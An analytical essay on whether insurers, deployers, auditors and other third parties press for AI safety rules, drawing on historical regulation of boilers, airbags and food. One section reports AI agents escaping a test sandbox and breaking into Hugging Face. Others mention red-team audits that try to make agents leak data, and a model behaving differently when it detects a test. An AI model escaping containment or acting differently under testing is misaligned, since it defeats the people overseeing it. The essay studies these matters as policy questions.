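Whether a party could cheaply drop, exclude or reprice the risk best separates those that pressed for a rule from those that did not. Leaving aside DuPont and SawStop, which sold remedies, all four parties that did not press for a rule had such an option. Of the five that did, four had none. The fifth case, the fire insurers, is unclear, because they could have refused to insure buildings with electric light but would have lost those customers.

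It is debatable, however, whether car insurers faced a difficult exit. They could not avoid cars without airbags, but they could raise premiums to cover the injuries. If that counts as an easy exit, then car insurers campaigned for years despite having one. A difficult exit is therefore probably very important, but the cases do not prove that it is necessary.

Bearing the loss looks necessary for insurers and customers, since they have little other reason to care. It is clearly not enough, because property and cyber insurers also bore losses but did not drive regulation. Companies that sell remedies do not need to bear the loss, since they can profit from a rule without having lost anything. Being large or organised may also be necessary, but almost every party in the table was, so it cannot explain why some acted and others did not. The small companies that made airbags are a useful comparison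 because they mostly stayed quiet.

The other conditions seem helpful but not necessary. Food companies acted after very few contamination incidents. Car insurers wanted airbags even though the devices cost more than the expected insurance savings. The Chicago packers sought inspection even though they sold the meat themselves.

British boiler insurers met several of the seven conditions but fought state inspection because it would have replaced their main business. American boiler insurers accepted inspection laws that sent customers to them. An eighth condition therefore seems important, which is that the rule must not take away the party's own work. GM met all seven conditions, yet the government would probably have required unleaded petrol anyway, so the conditions help predict whether a party will support a rule but not whether its support will make a difference.

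The table has only eleven cases, but seven conditions that can each be present or absent allow 128 combinations. Readers can use the table to form possible explanations, but not to separate the effects of conditions that tend to occur together.

### The failures nobody recorded

Historians are more likely to write about an industry that changed the law than about one that complained but did nothing. Suppose 100 hazards each cost some third party money, and the third party wins a rule in 20 of those cases. If historians describe 18 of the 20 successes but only 8 of the 80 failures, a reader will find 18 successes in 26 cases, which is a success rate of 69 per cent instead of the true 20 per cent.

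The table is a better guide to what third parties need to succeed than to how often they succeed, because missing failures distort the second more. If every successful party had lacked an easy exit, finding fifty more failures would not change that. But those failures could show that many parties without an easy exit also failed, and that lacking one was far from enough.

Research on disasters has the same problem. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Recalibrating risk* that they studied oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises after which regulation typically changed. They wanted to know how regulation changed rather than how often it did.

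A fairer study would start with hazards instead of rules. It might list every type of insurance in which claims rose sharply over a given period, then check whether the insurers asked for a law.

### How much influence does the insurance lobby have?

Studies of tort reform come closer to this design because they include places that passed no reforms. Deng and Zanjani (2018), in *What Drives Tort Reform Legislation?*, examined when American states adopted four common limits on liability between 1971 and 2005. Their model estimates the chance that a state without a given reform will adopt it in a particular year. It uses data from both Florida, which passed many of these reforms, and South Carolina, which passed none.

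The strongest predictor was the amount of litigation, measured by liability insurers' losses and the numbers of lawyers and cases. States also acted sooner if Republicans controlled the government or one party held both the legislature and the governorship.

Trout cites this study as finding surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby had a large influence. That may be right, but one of the measures, insurers' losses, makes it hard to be sure. Higher losses may persuade legislators that the courts need reform, but they also give insurers more reason to lobby, so high losses would predict reform whether or not lobbying caused it.

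*The Causes and Effects of Liability Reform* (Campbell, Kessler and Shepherd, 1995) found that politically conservative states were generally more likely to reduce liability between 1969 and 1990. States with few doctors per person were also more likely to adopt reforms, which is odd if a group's numbers give it power, since doctors stood to gain from lower liability. The model included lawyers and doctors but had no measure of insurers' strength.

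Insurers also had help from their customers. According to Campbell and colleagues, legislatures in the 1970s were responding to doctors' complaints about the price of malpractice insurance, and by the 1980s manufacturers were complaining too. An insurer that raises its premiums can prompt its policyholders to lobby, even if it does little lobbying itself.

Financial interests can measurably affect legislators' votes. Matter and Stutzer (2015) found that lawyers in Congress were 7.3 percentage points less likely than other members to vote for tort reform. In state legislatures the gap was 6.9 points. But these lawyers could vote on the reforms themselves, whereas an insurer has to persuade a legislator.

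Tort reform is an imperfect test of whether insurers can win safety rules, because producers usually support it. If insurers had little influence on tort reform even with producers as allies, they would probably have less influence on safety rules when producers opposed them.

### Would public anger have been enough?

Many scholars of regulation argue more simply that a disaster shocks the public and politicians respond with a law. Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), call this view a commonplace and describe it as an alternative to the theory that industries capture regulation. It fits several of the historical cases. New York made companies bury their electric wires after the wires had killed people, Massachusetts passed its boiler law after the Brockton explosion, and the 1906 meat law followed *The Jungle*. Third parties may only have adjusted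 rules that were already coming.

Disasters do not reliably produce safety rules. Balleisen and colleagues suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy led to no significant regulatory change, while the American acid rain programme of 1990 began without a crisis. Hundreds of deaths from boiler explosions in the 1860s did not lead Britain to pass an inspection law.

Public alarm can even help the opponents of regulation. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found that states with Republican-controlled legislatures passed twice as many laws loosening gun restrictions in the year after a mass shooting. Shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws tightening them. Poliquin reports elsewhere that legislatures considered 15 per cent more firearm bills in the year after a shooting. Shootings therefore led legislatures to consider more gun laws,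 but the party in power determined which laws passed.

A disaster is more likely to lead to real change if somebody has already prepared a reform. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists this first among the factors that separate significant responses from cosmetic ones. The others include how severe the harm was, whether people feel it could happen to them, and whether similar disasters keep occurring. He adds that the process often takes a decade or more. Regulation of London's gasworks came faster. According to Fressoz, an explosion killed 12 people in 1865, and the city set up a board to oversee gas safety in 1872.

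The American drug law of 1938 had a similar history. Congress was already holding hearings on new food and drug legislation in December 1933. The Food and Drug Administration's *How did the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act come about?* identifies the tipping point as 1937, when an untested medicine killed scores of patients, many of them children.

Third parties can play a role even where public anger determines the timing of regulation, because they can prepare a proposal and keep promoting it between disasters. Hartford Steam Boiler had published boiler standards long before Brockton, and fire insurers had a wiring code ready for cities to adopt.

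The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which was separate from that year's meat act, supports this view. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) found that businesses, reformers and federal officials all tried to shape the law, while journalists influenced when it passed. Several bills had failed since the 1890s because the competing interests could not agree. For example, makers of one type of baking powder wanted rules that would hurt makers of another. Sinclair's novel and many magazine exposés then made it easier to form a coalition. But the businesses gained less than they had expected because they could not fully control the agency that enforced the law or the legal environment it worked in.

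Public anger probably explains the timing of many of these rules, while third parties more often influenced what the rules required. The airbag rule is the best evidence that a third party can do more, because insurers helped preserve it when the government wanted to drop it.

### Regulators in a race

Waiting for a disaster can make a technology politically harder to regulate, because the industry keeps growing in the meantime. The economist Steven Callander makes this argument about AI in a short paper, *Regulating AI* (2025). People learn about many of a new technology's harms only by using it widely, but wide use also makes the industry bigger and therefore more politically powerful. By the time regulators know which rule would be best, the industry may be strong enough to block it.

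Callander explains that an industry's power depends on the votes it can deliver, directly or indirectly, so its power does not rise in exact proportion to its sales. It depends on how many people work in the industry and its supply chain, how sympathetic the public is, how much money the industry has and where its voters live. He cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

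Early firms can also use their power to lobby for technical standards that favor their own approach over their competitors'. Newcomers then have a reason to copy the established technology, and a better or safer approach may never get a proper trial.

Callander proposes two kinds of remedy. Lawmakers could weaken the link between market power and politics by giving authority to an independent agency before the industry is strong, although the industry might later capture the agency. They could also shape the industry so that the richest firms are not the ones with the most jobs and public sympathy. Firms with competing interests might then lobby against each other and reveal what they know about the technology's harms.

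His paper sketches an argument but does not test it with data. He also says little about outside businesses that lose money as the technology spreads. Their losses grow with the industry, so in principle their political strength could grow too.

Interested third parties usually start late, which puts them at a disadvantage. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market often sell small policies and learn the size of the risk from claims. Suppose a technology costs insurers 1 per cent of its makers' sales, and insurers begin to organise once their losses reach $50 million a year, when the makers' sales are $5 billion. If sales double every year and insurers need two years to collect evidence and agree on a proposal, they will then face an industry with sales of $20 billion. If the technology costs insurers only 0.1 per cent of sales, they will face one with sales of $200 billion. So the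 less harm a technology does per dollar of sales, the stronger its makers will be when anyone organises against them.

### Do third parties always arrive late?

Steam boilers broadly fit Callander's argument. France set its standards while steam engines were still rare there and, according to Fressoz, before any boiler had exploded in the country. Britain already had thousands of boilers and delayed setting standards, partly because its factory owners were politically strong. Applying a standard to all existing boilers would also have been impractical, and exempting old boilers would have been unfair to buyers of new ones.

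An early start did not make regulation permanent in France either. Industrialists had already softened the first ban in the 1820s, and their pressure helped to end the main rules in 1865, when France had about 25,000 steam engines. Those rules were still valuable, because they had lasted about forty years.

Asbestos claims reached insurers only after it was too late to prevent the harm. Car insurers were also late, in that carmakers were already powerful, but the insurers still got their mandate. It helped that they were already large and long established, so they did not have to build strength while the carmakers grew.

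Other parties acted early. Fire insurers wrote wiring rules while electric lighting was new, because they already insured the buildings that might burn. GM called for unleaded petrol before it had sold cars that needed it, because its engineers could predict the damage leaded petrol would do. Insurers also acted early on the "Y2K" problem, the feared failure of computers at the start of 2000. Trout writes that alarming stories led insurers to exclude the resulting losses from their policies and to press customers to fix their systems. But the insurers acted through contracts, and the exclusions gave them less reason to ask for a law.

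Third parties that start early can still face strong opponents, because an industry can have political power before it has many sales if enough people expect to profit from it. Food companies pressed for tighter controls on drug-producing crops while the crops were still in field trials, and they already faced opposition from politicians in farm states that hoped to profit.

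## Who has a stake in making AI safer today?

Some of the most prominent calls to regulate AI come from the companies that make it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave American lawmakers its own draft safety bill (Ghaffary, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). Weeks later its chief executive and OpenAI's renewed their calls to rein in AI development (Eastland, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems*, 2026). Both companies are *frontier developers*, meaning they train the most capable AI models. However sincere they are, they are not third parties, because they produce the technology that would be regulated.

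The possible third parties are insurers, auditors, copyright owners, performers, companies harmed by other people's AI systems, and *deployers*, the businesses that use another company's model in their own products or work. Many already set conditions for the firms they deal with, but far fewer have asked for public rules. Most of the hazards that cost them money are not catastrophic ones like an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

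### Insurers and the new exclusions

Most business insurance policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses, because insurers drafted the wording before companies used much AI. Insurers call this silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Silent cover gives insurers a stake in AI safety because they may have to pay for AI mistakes they did not account for when setting premiums.

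Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording that removes their stake in making AI safer. Verisk, which supplies policy forms to much of the industry, wrote three exclusions for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) from a company's general liability policy. A narrower one removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injuries and damage caused by products a company has sold or work it has finished.

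CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of the requests by April. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. But an insurer that files three forms in 49 states makes 147 filings, so about 16 such insurers could account for the total.

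Filing a form also doesn't commit an insurer to using it. American International Group says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, and in July a Verisk executive who helped write the exclusions did not know how many insurers were using them. Customers may also resist the exclusions. In October the largest broker, Marsh, told leading insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would recommend clients look elsewhere for cover. Marsh earns its money by arranging insurance, so the letter is better evidence of demand for cover than of demand for safer AI.

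Some insurers sell cover for AI with conditions attached. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters ask customers structured questions about how they govern AI, and that Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring its performance. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products.

The sums insured are small, however. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to a limit of $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has cover of roughly $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion out of its own funds to settle a single copyright case. The head of Testudo, an insurer that specialises in AI, told reporters that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warns in its share-sale documents that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic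 incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Insurers therefore price fairly ordinary hazards, such as a chatbot that defames somebody, a robot that injures a worker or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) that leaks customer records. Better control over agents would reduce some of these losses and some of the gravest dangers too, but an insurer can also avoid the losses by excluding them when it renews the policy.

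### What have insurers asked lawmakers for?

As of early December 2026, no insurer or insurance trade body appears to have lobbied for a law to make frontier models safer. Some may have done so in private. Their public statements mostly concern liability, their own use of AI, or cars.

European insurers opposed the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. In October 2024 Insurance Europe (2024), the federation of European insurers, called for the directive's withdrawal. It argued that vague rules on evidence would increase litigation and deter insurers from offering cover, and that a revised law on defective products already applied to AI.

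Insurance Europe repeated the call in January 2025 and also opposed compulsory AI insurance. It considered AI uses too varied and the data too limited for a compulsory scheme, and warned that policyholders might take too few precautions if they expected an insurer to pay. The Commission withdrew the directive in February 2025, as Nannini notes in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*. Technology companies had opposed it too, so it is unclear how much the insurers influenced the decision.

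British boiler insurers wanted stricter liability, which brought them customers. They could inspect a boiler and knew roughly how often boilers exploded. European insurers would also have gained customers from stricter liability for AI, but they did not know what premiums to charge.

Insurers have often commented on other AI laws as businesses that use AI themselves. In its *Position Paper on the EU Commission Digital Package*, the German insurers' association (GDV) welcomed an EU proposal to simplify digital rules. In March 2026 APCIA (a trade association of American property and casualty insurers) and the Rhode Island Insurance Federation (2026) told a Rhode Island senator that a bill on health insurers' use of AI might accidentally cover property insurers as well. Insurance regulators have been bolder. Their national association, NAIC, objected when the House of Representatives voted for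 a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, but it does not speak for insurers.

Aon has probably come closest to asking for an AI safety law. In July 2025 its executive Kevin Kalinich asked a Senate subcommittee for a national framework of principles for AI, including more transparency about models' inputs and outputs, so that underwriters could judge the risk. He spoke well of a bill that would make AI firms disclose technical documents in return for incentives modelled on the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that protects makers of anti-terrorism technology from lawsuits. *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich* (2025) also mentions critics' view that the EU's AI Act may stifle innovation. His proposals would make AI easier to insure and might also make it safer, but partly by giving developers some protection from liability in return for disclosure. Aon, like Marsh, is a broker and does not usually pay the claims.

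Self-driving cars are the exception to this reticence. Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026) summarises statements that APCIA and the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies sent to a Senate committee in February 2026. The mutual insurers wanted "rigorous oversight" and proof that the cars were safe. APCIA wanted clear safety standards and access to the data that cars record. Both groups insisted that states keep control over insurance and liability.

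These are real requests for public safety rules on an AI product, and insurers know what the hazard costs because they have paid for car crashes for a century. Their motives are less clear, because a demanding safety test prevents crashes but also delays a technology that could shrink the car insurance business. APCIA's *Insuring Autonomy* (2026) gives the association's goal as the "safe and efficient introduction" of the technology, with freedom for insurers to develop new products and prices. A truckers' association that wants compulsory disclosure by manufacturers has similarly mixed motives, because its members could lose work to self-driving lorries. Rules about cars would also do little to control a frontier model that helps design a weapon.

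### A private standard for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is making the most deliberate attempt to repeat the history of fire insurance. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes the plan, in which auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and an agent that passes can get better insurance terms. This gives suppliers a reason to fix their agents and customers a reason to trust them.

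The standard covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* by Sigman (2026), who works for a firm that sells AIUC-1 audits. AIUC first looks for gaps and helps the company close them, then tests the agent against realistic attacks. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence.

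The "society" area is the one relevant to catastrophic risk, because it requires safeguards against cyberattacks and threats to national security. But a certificate covers only one company's use of an agent. A bank could certify a customer service agent that blocks every dangerous topic, while anyone could still use the underlying model through another product. A company can also meet some of this area's requirements with documents alone.

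AIUC's founders have been unenthusiastic about public regulation. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that top-down rules are "hard to get right". In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that government rules will either restrict too much or quickly become obsolete, while markets can adapt faster.

Their position has since moved a little. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments make companies disclose severe AI incidents. Its many co-authors include staff of Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. This is encouraging because cyber insurers never pressed hard for compulsory reporting. However, it is a recommendation rather than a lobbying campaign, and the contributors did not speak for their employers.

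The report also proposes a research body like the car insurers' Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. However, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at the company that supplied the model. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so a fault in one model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. The exclusion is prudent, but those correlated losses are the ones that would make insurers care how frontier developers build their models.

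AIUC also has some ties to the producers. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and one of Anthropic's founders invested in AIUC. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings about silent cover overblown and part of a push to sell new products.

### What should deployers want?

A company that deploys an AI model can lose a lot when the model fails. CSIS notes that AI suppliers cap their liability in their contracts, which leaves the deployer with the rest of any loss. If the deployer's insurer excludes AI, the deployer has to cover that loss itself. It may also struggle to find a safer supplier, because a few companies supply most of the models. The historical evidence suggests that such a firm has good reason to want rules for the developer.

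*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a formal model to examine how the effects of a safety rule depend on whom it binds. A developer first decides how much to invest in the performance and safety of a general-purpose AI model. A deployer then improves both for its own market, and the two companies share the revenue. The law can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the finished product or both.

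This simplified example uses invented figures and ignores performance. Each point of safety adds $20 million to revenue, which the two companies split equally. Adding *n* points costs a company *n*² million dollars. Without any rule, each company adds five points, because a sixth would cost it $11 million more and bring it only $10 million.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
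|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | $75m | $75m |
| Finished product must reach 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | $80m | $16m |
| Developer must reach 7 | 7 | 5 | 12 | $71m | $95m |
| Developer must reach 7 and finished product 14 | 7 | 7 | 14 | $91m | $91m |

The rule in the second row requires less safety than the product already had, but it binds only the deployer, and the developer can take advantage of that. If the developer does nothing, the deployer still has to reach eight points, so the developer saves $25 million in costs and gives up only $20 million in revenue. The product ends up *less* safe than it was without the rule, which Laufer and colleagues call backfiring. They prove that some weak rule will backfire whenever costs rise quadratically, as they do here, and the companies would have invested in both performance and safety without the rule. A rule that binds only the developer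 does not backfire.

Both companies do better under the last rule than under none. A point of safety is worth $20 million to the two together but only $10 million to the company that pays for it, so without a rule each invests too little. Under the rule, each can count on the other to invest as well. But the deployer does best under a rule that binds only the developer, and that rule costs the developer $4 million, so the two have reason to disagree about which rule to adopt.

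The result depends on the assumption that customers pay more for safer products. That is plausible for a medical assistant that makes fewer errors, but much less plausible for a precaution that protects only strangers. If safety brought in no revenue, neither company in the example would add any unless a rule required it.

### What European businesses asked for

The EU's AI Act gave deployers a chance to ask for duties on developers, but they disagreed about what they wanted. In June 2023, soon after the European Parliament voted to regulate *foundation models* (large models on which other companies build), more than 150 executives signed an open letter against the draft, warning that it would damage Europe's competitiveness. They included leaders of Siemens, Airbus, Renault and Heineken. Most of the signatories' companies were more likely to use foundation models than to make them.

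The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, argued that the developers of foundation models should bear responsibility, because otherwise the burden would fall on the smaller firms that build on those models. This fits the third row of the table and is the best example so far of downstream firms supporting public rules for AI developers. But the small firms were at least as worried about the cost of complying as about the hazard, and a law that imposed no duties on either developers or deployers might also have satisfied many of them.

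The final EU AI Act placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable. In July 2025, a month before these duties took effect, more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. Large deployers expected to gain more from having powerful models soon than they would lose from the models' faults.

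Meanwhile, businesses have been making private demands of their suppliers. Sigman writes that corporate buyers increasingly consider AI governance when evaluating vendors, and that companies in healthcare and finance face growing demands to prove they use AI responsibly. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1, lists JP Morgan, Salesforce and Oracle among the other members. Some of these companies sell AI agents as well as buy them, and a certificate helps sellers close deals.

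Deployers mainly want agents that do not leak data, invent answers or take unauthorised actions. Work on unauthorised actions overlaps with research on keeping powerful systems under control, but leaks and wrong answers have little to do with catastrophe. A hospital whose AI note-taker works well also has no more to lose than anyone else if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack.

### Damage from somebody else's agent

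In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said it had contained the breach. It was not OpenAI's customer in this test, so it could not have protected itself by writing conditions into a contract.

According to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, the victim's own cyber insurance may well cover lost business and the cost of responding to such an attack and restoring data, since typical policies pay for unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. Recovering money from the developer is harder, because the victim would generally have to show that the developer had failed to take reasonable steps, not merely that its agent had "gone rogue".

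The insurer that pays first is therefore likely to have no power over the developer. It cannot inspect the sandbox, and it has no policy with the developer that it could refuse to renew. It also cannot easily drop the risk. Stewarts expects brokers and policyholders to fiercely resist AI exclusions in cyber policies, and a policy that left out attacks by AI agents might hardly be worth buying. Cyber insurers look like the most promising candidates because they bear a loss they cannot easily avoid, and only a public rule on containment would reach the companies that cause it.

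None of them appears to have asked for such a rule. Few agents have caused losses like this so far, and if such losses become common, an insurer can raise its premiums or argue over the wording of a policy. Winning that argument might save the insurer more than good sandboxing of agents would. Suppose a rogue agent breaks into one company 1,000 times and does $50,000 of damage each time, and the company's policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $10 million limit. If the intrusions count as one event, the company has lost $50 million and the insurer pays the full $10 million. If they count as 1,000 events, each loss is smaller than the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

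Of the hazards that already cost third parties money, this one overlaps most with catastrophic risk. An agent that escapes its developer and hides its actions is a small version of the loss of control that many researchers fear. But Hugging Face is an imperfect advocate for rules against it. Its business grows as people share and use more models, so it has reason to favour careful testing but much less reason to favour limits on what developers may build or release.

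### Copyright owners and performers

Copyright owners have already obtained more money from a frontier developer than most victims of AI could hope to get. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Copyright claims made up 11.2 per cent of the cases in a study of AI litigation by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal. Copyright owners also have political influence. Mondaq's *White House Releases National Legislative Policy Framework For AI* lists protection for creators and publishers among the seven aims of the administration's March 2026 plan.

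Copyright holders want payment or control over the use of their work, which has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A developer that buys a licence for every book it uses can satisfy them completely and still train a model with dangerous abilities. Large licence fees might slow developers down, but they could equally favour the richest ones.

Performers fear that studios will replace them with digital copies. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike for almost four months in 2023 and won contract terms that require consent and pay for such copies, a form of private regulation. The union went further in 2024, when it urged California's governor to sign S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths from a weapon made with a model's help. The governor vetoed it. The law that California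 passed a year later requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards but, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out, does not focus on making them liable for harm.

The actors' union is the clearest case of a group with money at stake in AI supporting a bill to prevent catastrophes. But the bill would have done nothing for actors' pay and did not regulate digital copies of them, so the union acted more like a campaigner than an interested third party. Its financial dispute over AI may still have mattered, by giving it the staff, expertise and allies to take part.

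### Auditors

Auditors are the only candidates who have directly gained business from a new agreement. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under an accord with the White House, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors would gain more from a law that made these voluntary commitments permanent and extended them to other companies.

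An auditor has a stake in selling audits rather than in reducing a particular hazard. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, advertises audits of companies' policies, processes and controls for the AIUC-1 standard. How much these audits address catastrophic risk depends on what the client requests or the law requires. An auditor could test whether a model gives useful help with biological weapons or can escape its sandbox, or it could only confirm that the company has a policy about both.

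Auditors may have a financial incentive to favour regulation of ordinary uses of AI. Suppose a thorough audit of a frontier developer costs $5 million and a routine audit of a deployer costs $200,000 (both figures are invented). Auditing six developers would then bring in $30 million a year, while a law that covered 1,000 deployers would bring in $200 million. Auditors would have good financial reason to lobby for the law covering deployers, even though it would not address the gravest dangers.

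The company under audit also usually chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a more lenient one next time. A similar arrangement contributed to inflated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that their company also insures the agents it certifies, so certifying one carelessly could cost them money. But an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, and for frontier developers the limits are far below the harm they might do.

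David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, has suggested another way to give the accord some force. If staff report a safety problem internally and the company ignores it, an insurer might in some circumstances use the report to refuse cover for the directors, who could then have to pay damages themselves. This would give directors a strong personal reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to keep it out of writing, as often happens after cyberattacks.

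## Why might nobody have a stake in the gravest AI hazards?

Most of the AI losses that third parties already bear are tiny compared with those that most worry researchers. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a discount that its chatbot invented. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) suggests that a catastrophe involving AI could cost as much or more. An insurer can have almost no financial reason to prevent an engineered pandemic, even if it has a good one to prevent mistaken discounts.

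### Three levels of harm

| Level | Examples | Who would pay | What an insurer gains from prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small losses | Invented discounts, leaked records | Deployers and their insurers | Most of the saving, until premiums fall |
| Large accidents | A fault that stops thousands of businesses working | Insurers up to their limits, then the businesses themselves | Lower claims, up to the limits |
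| Civilisation-scale catastrophe | An engineered pandemic, loss of control over AI | Mostly victims and governments | Little or nothing |

Insurers can cope with large losses. Wolf River Electric, an American solar company, wants more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary included a made-up lawsuit against the company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Aon's Kevin Kalinich thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company.

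Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cause less than about $50 billion in losses, and virtually none for larger ones. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, falls below that threshold, with American losses in the tens of billions. The September 2001 attacks cost the United States roughly $150 billion in today's money, about three times the threshold.

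### What a policy limit does

An insurer that covers a developer for up to $50 million would pay $50 million whether an accident did $100 million of damage or $100 billion, so it gains nothing from preventing the extra damage.

The limit also affects which precautions the insurer wants. Suppose the $100 billion accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. A precaution that halves this chance prevents $50 million of expected damage a year, but saves the insurer only $25,000. An emergency shutdown system that leaves the chance unchanged but reduces the damage to $100 million prevents almost $100 million of expected damage a year, but saves the insurer nothing. If the developer's everyday errors cost the insurer $2 million a year, reducing them by a tenth saves it $200,000. The insurer therefore has a financial incentive to work on the everyday errors first.

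Higher insurance limits would help only up to a point. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. An insurer also cannot lose more than its own capital. If it has $10 billion, a claim for $1 trillion costs its owners no more than a claim for $10 billion. Weil concludes that insurers are themselves judgment-proof against the most extreme risks, and that premiums are unlikely to reflect those risks.

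Life insurers may be a partial exception, because they usually pay out whatever the cause of death. A life insurer with $50 billion of capital and 10 million policies of $100,000 each would lose $5 billion in a pandemic that killed one policyholder in 200, and one that killed one in 20 would bankrupt it. It should therefore want to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons, although its owners would lose no more in a still deadlier pandemic. If it also sold annuities, which pay customers an income until they die, it would recover part of the loss. Life insurers have not visibly lobbied for AI safety, and they would benefit just as much from better defences against natural diseases.

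### Can anyone profit from preventing extinction?

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. If it did, there would be no claimant, court or payout, so a liability insurer's expected claims would not rise even if the chance of extinction went from one in a million to one in ten.

Companies would have some money at stake, since extinction would destroy all their future profits. An insurer worth $50 billion gains $50,000 in expected value if the chance of extinction falls by one in a million, but it would not spend $1 million on lobbying to achieve this. If the world's companies were worth $100 trillion together, the same reduction would be worth $100 million to them, but each could leave the others to pay for the lobbying, which is Olson's free-rider problem. The insurer's managers also want to live, which is a much stronger reason to prevent extinction, but the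 rest of the public has the same reason.

The government often has the most money at stake in catastrophes that people survive. Trout and colleagues call it society's insurer of last resort, because it cannot credibly refuse to help after a disaster. As the regulator, it is not a third party, but its potential losses give it a financial reason to act. Its leaders may still not act, since prevention costs money now and voters rarely reward them for preventing disasters.

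### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Even where insurers could pay, they may not know what to charge. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that there will be enough incidents to reliably model catastrophic AI risks, or agreement about which safeguards work. Some incidents will also be hard to recognise as involving AI. If a criminal uses AI to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved.

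Insurers sometimes price risks without a long record of losses. Weil notes that they covered satellite launches before they had any loss history, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They can build causal models of how a disaster would unfold instead of counting past accidents. Such models exist for hurricanes, terrorism and the spread of disease.

The nuclear example is encouraging. Trout and colleagues report that insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of operating one reactor, while a government report of the time gave a figure of once in 20,000 years. A country with 50 reactors would therefore expect an incident every 8 years on the insurers' estimate, or every 400 years on the government's. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was roughly right.

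But insurers have done badly with dangers they had not thought about, such as the September 2001 attacks and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have recognised, even if they are unsure how likely it is, but struggle with one that nobody has imagined. Researchers have already described some routes to an AI catastrophe, which should help. Testing is harder than it was for reactors, though, because an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Even an accurate price would not give the insurer a reason to care about damage above its coverage limit.

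### One fault, thousands of claims

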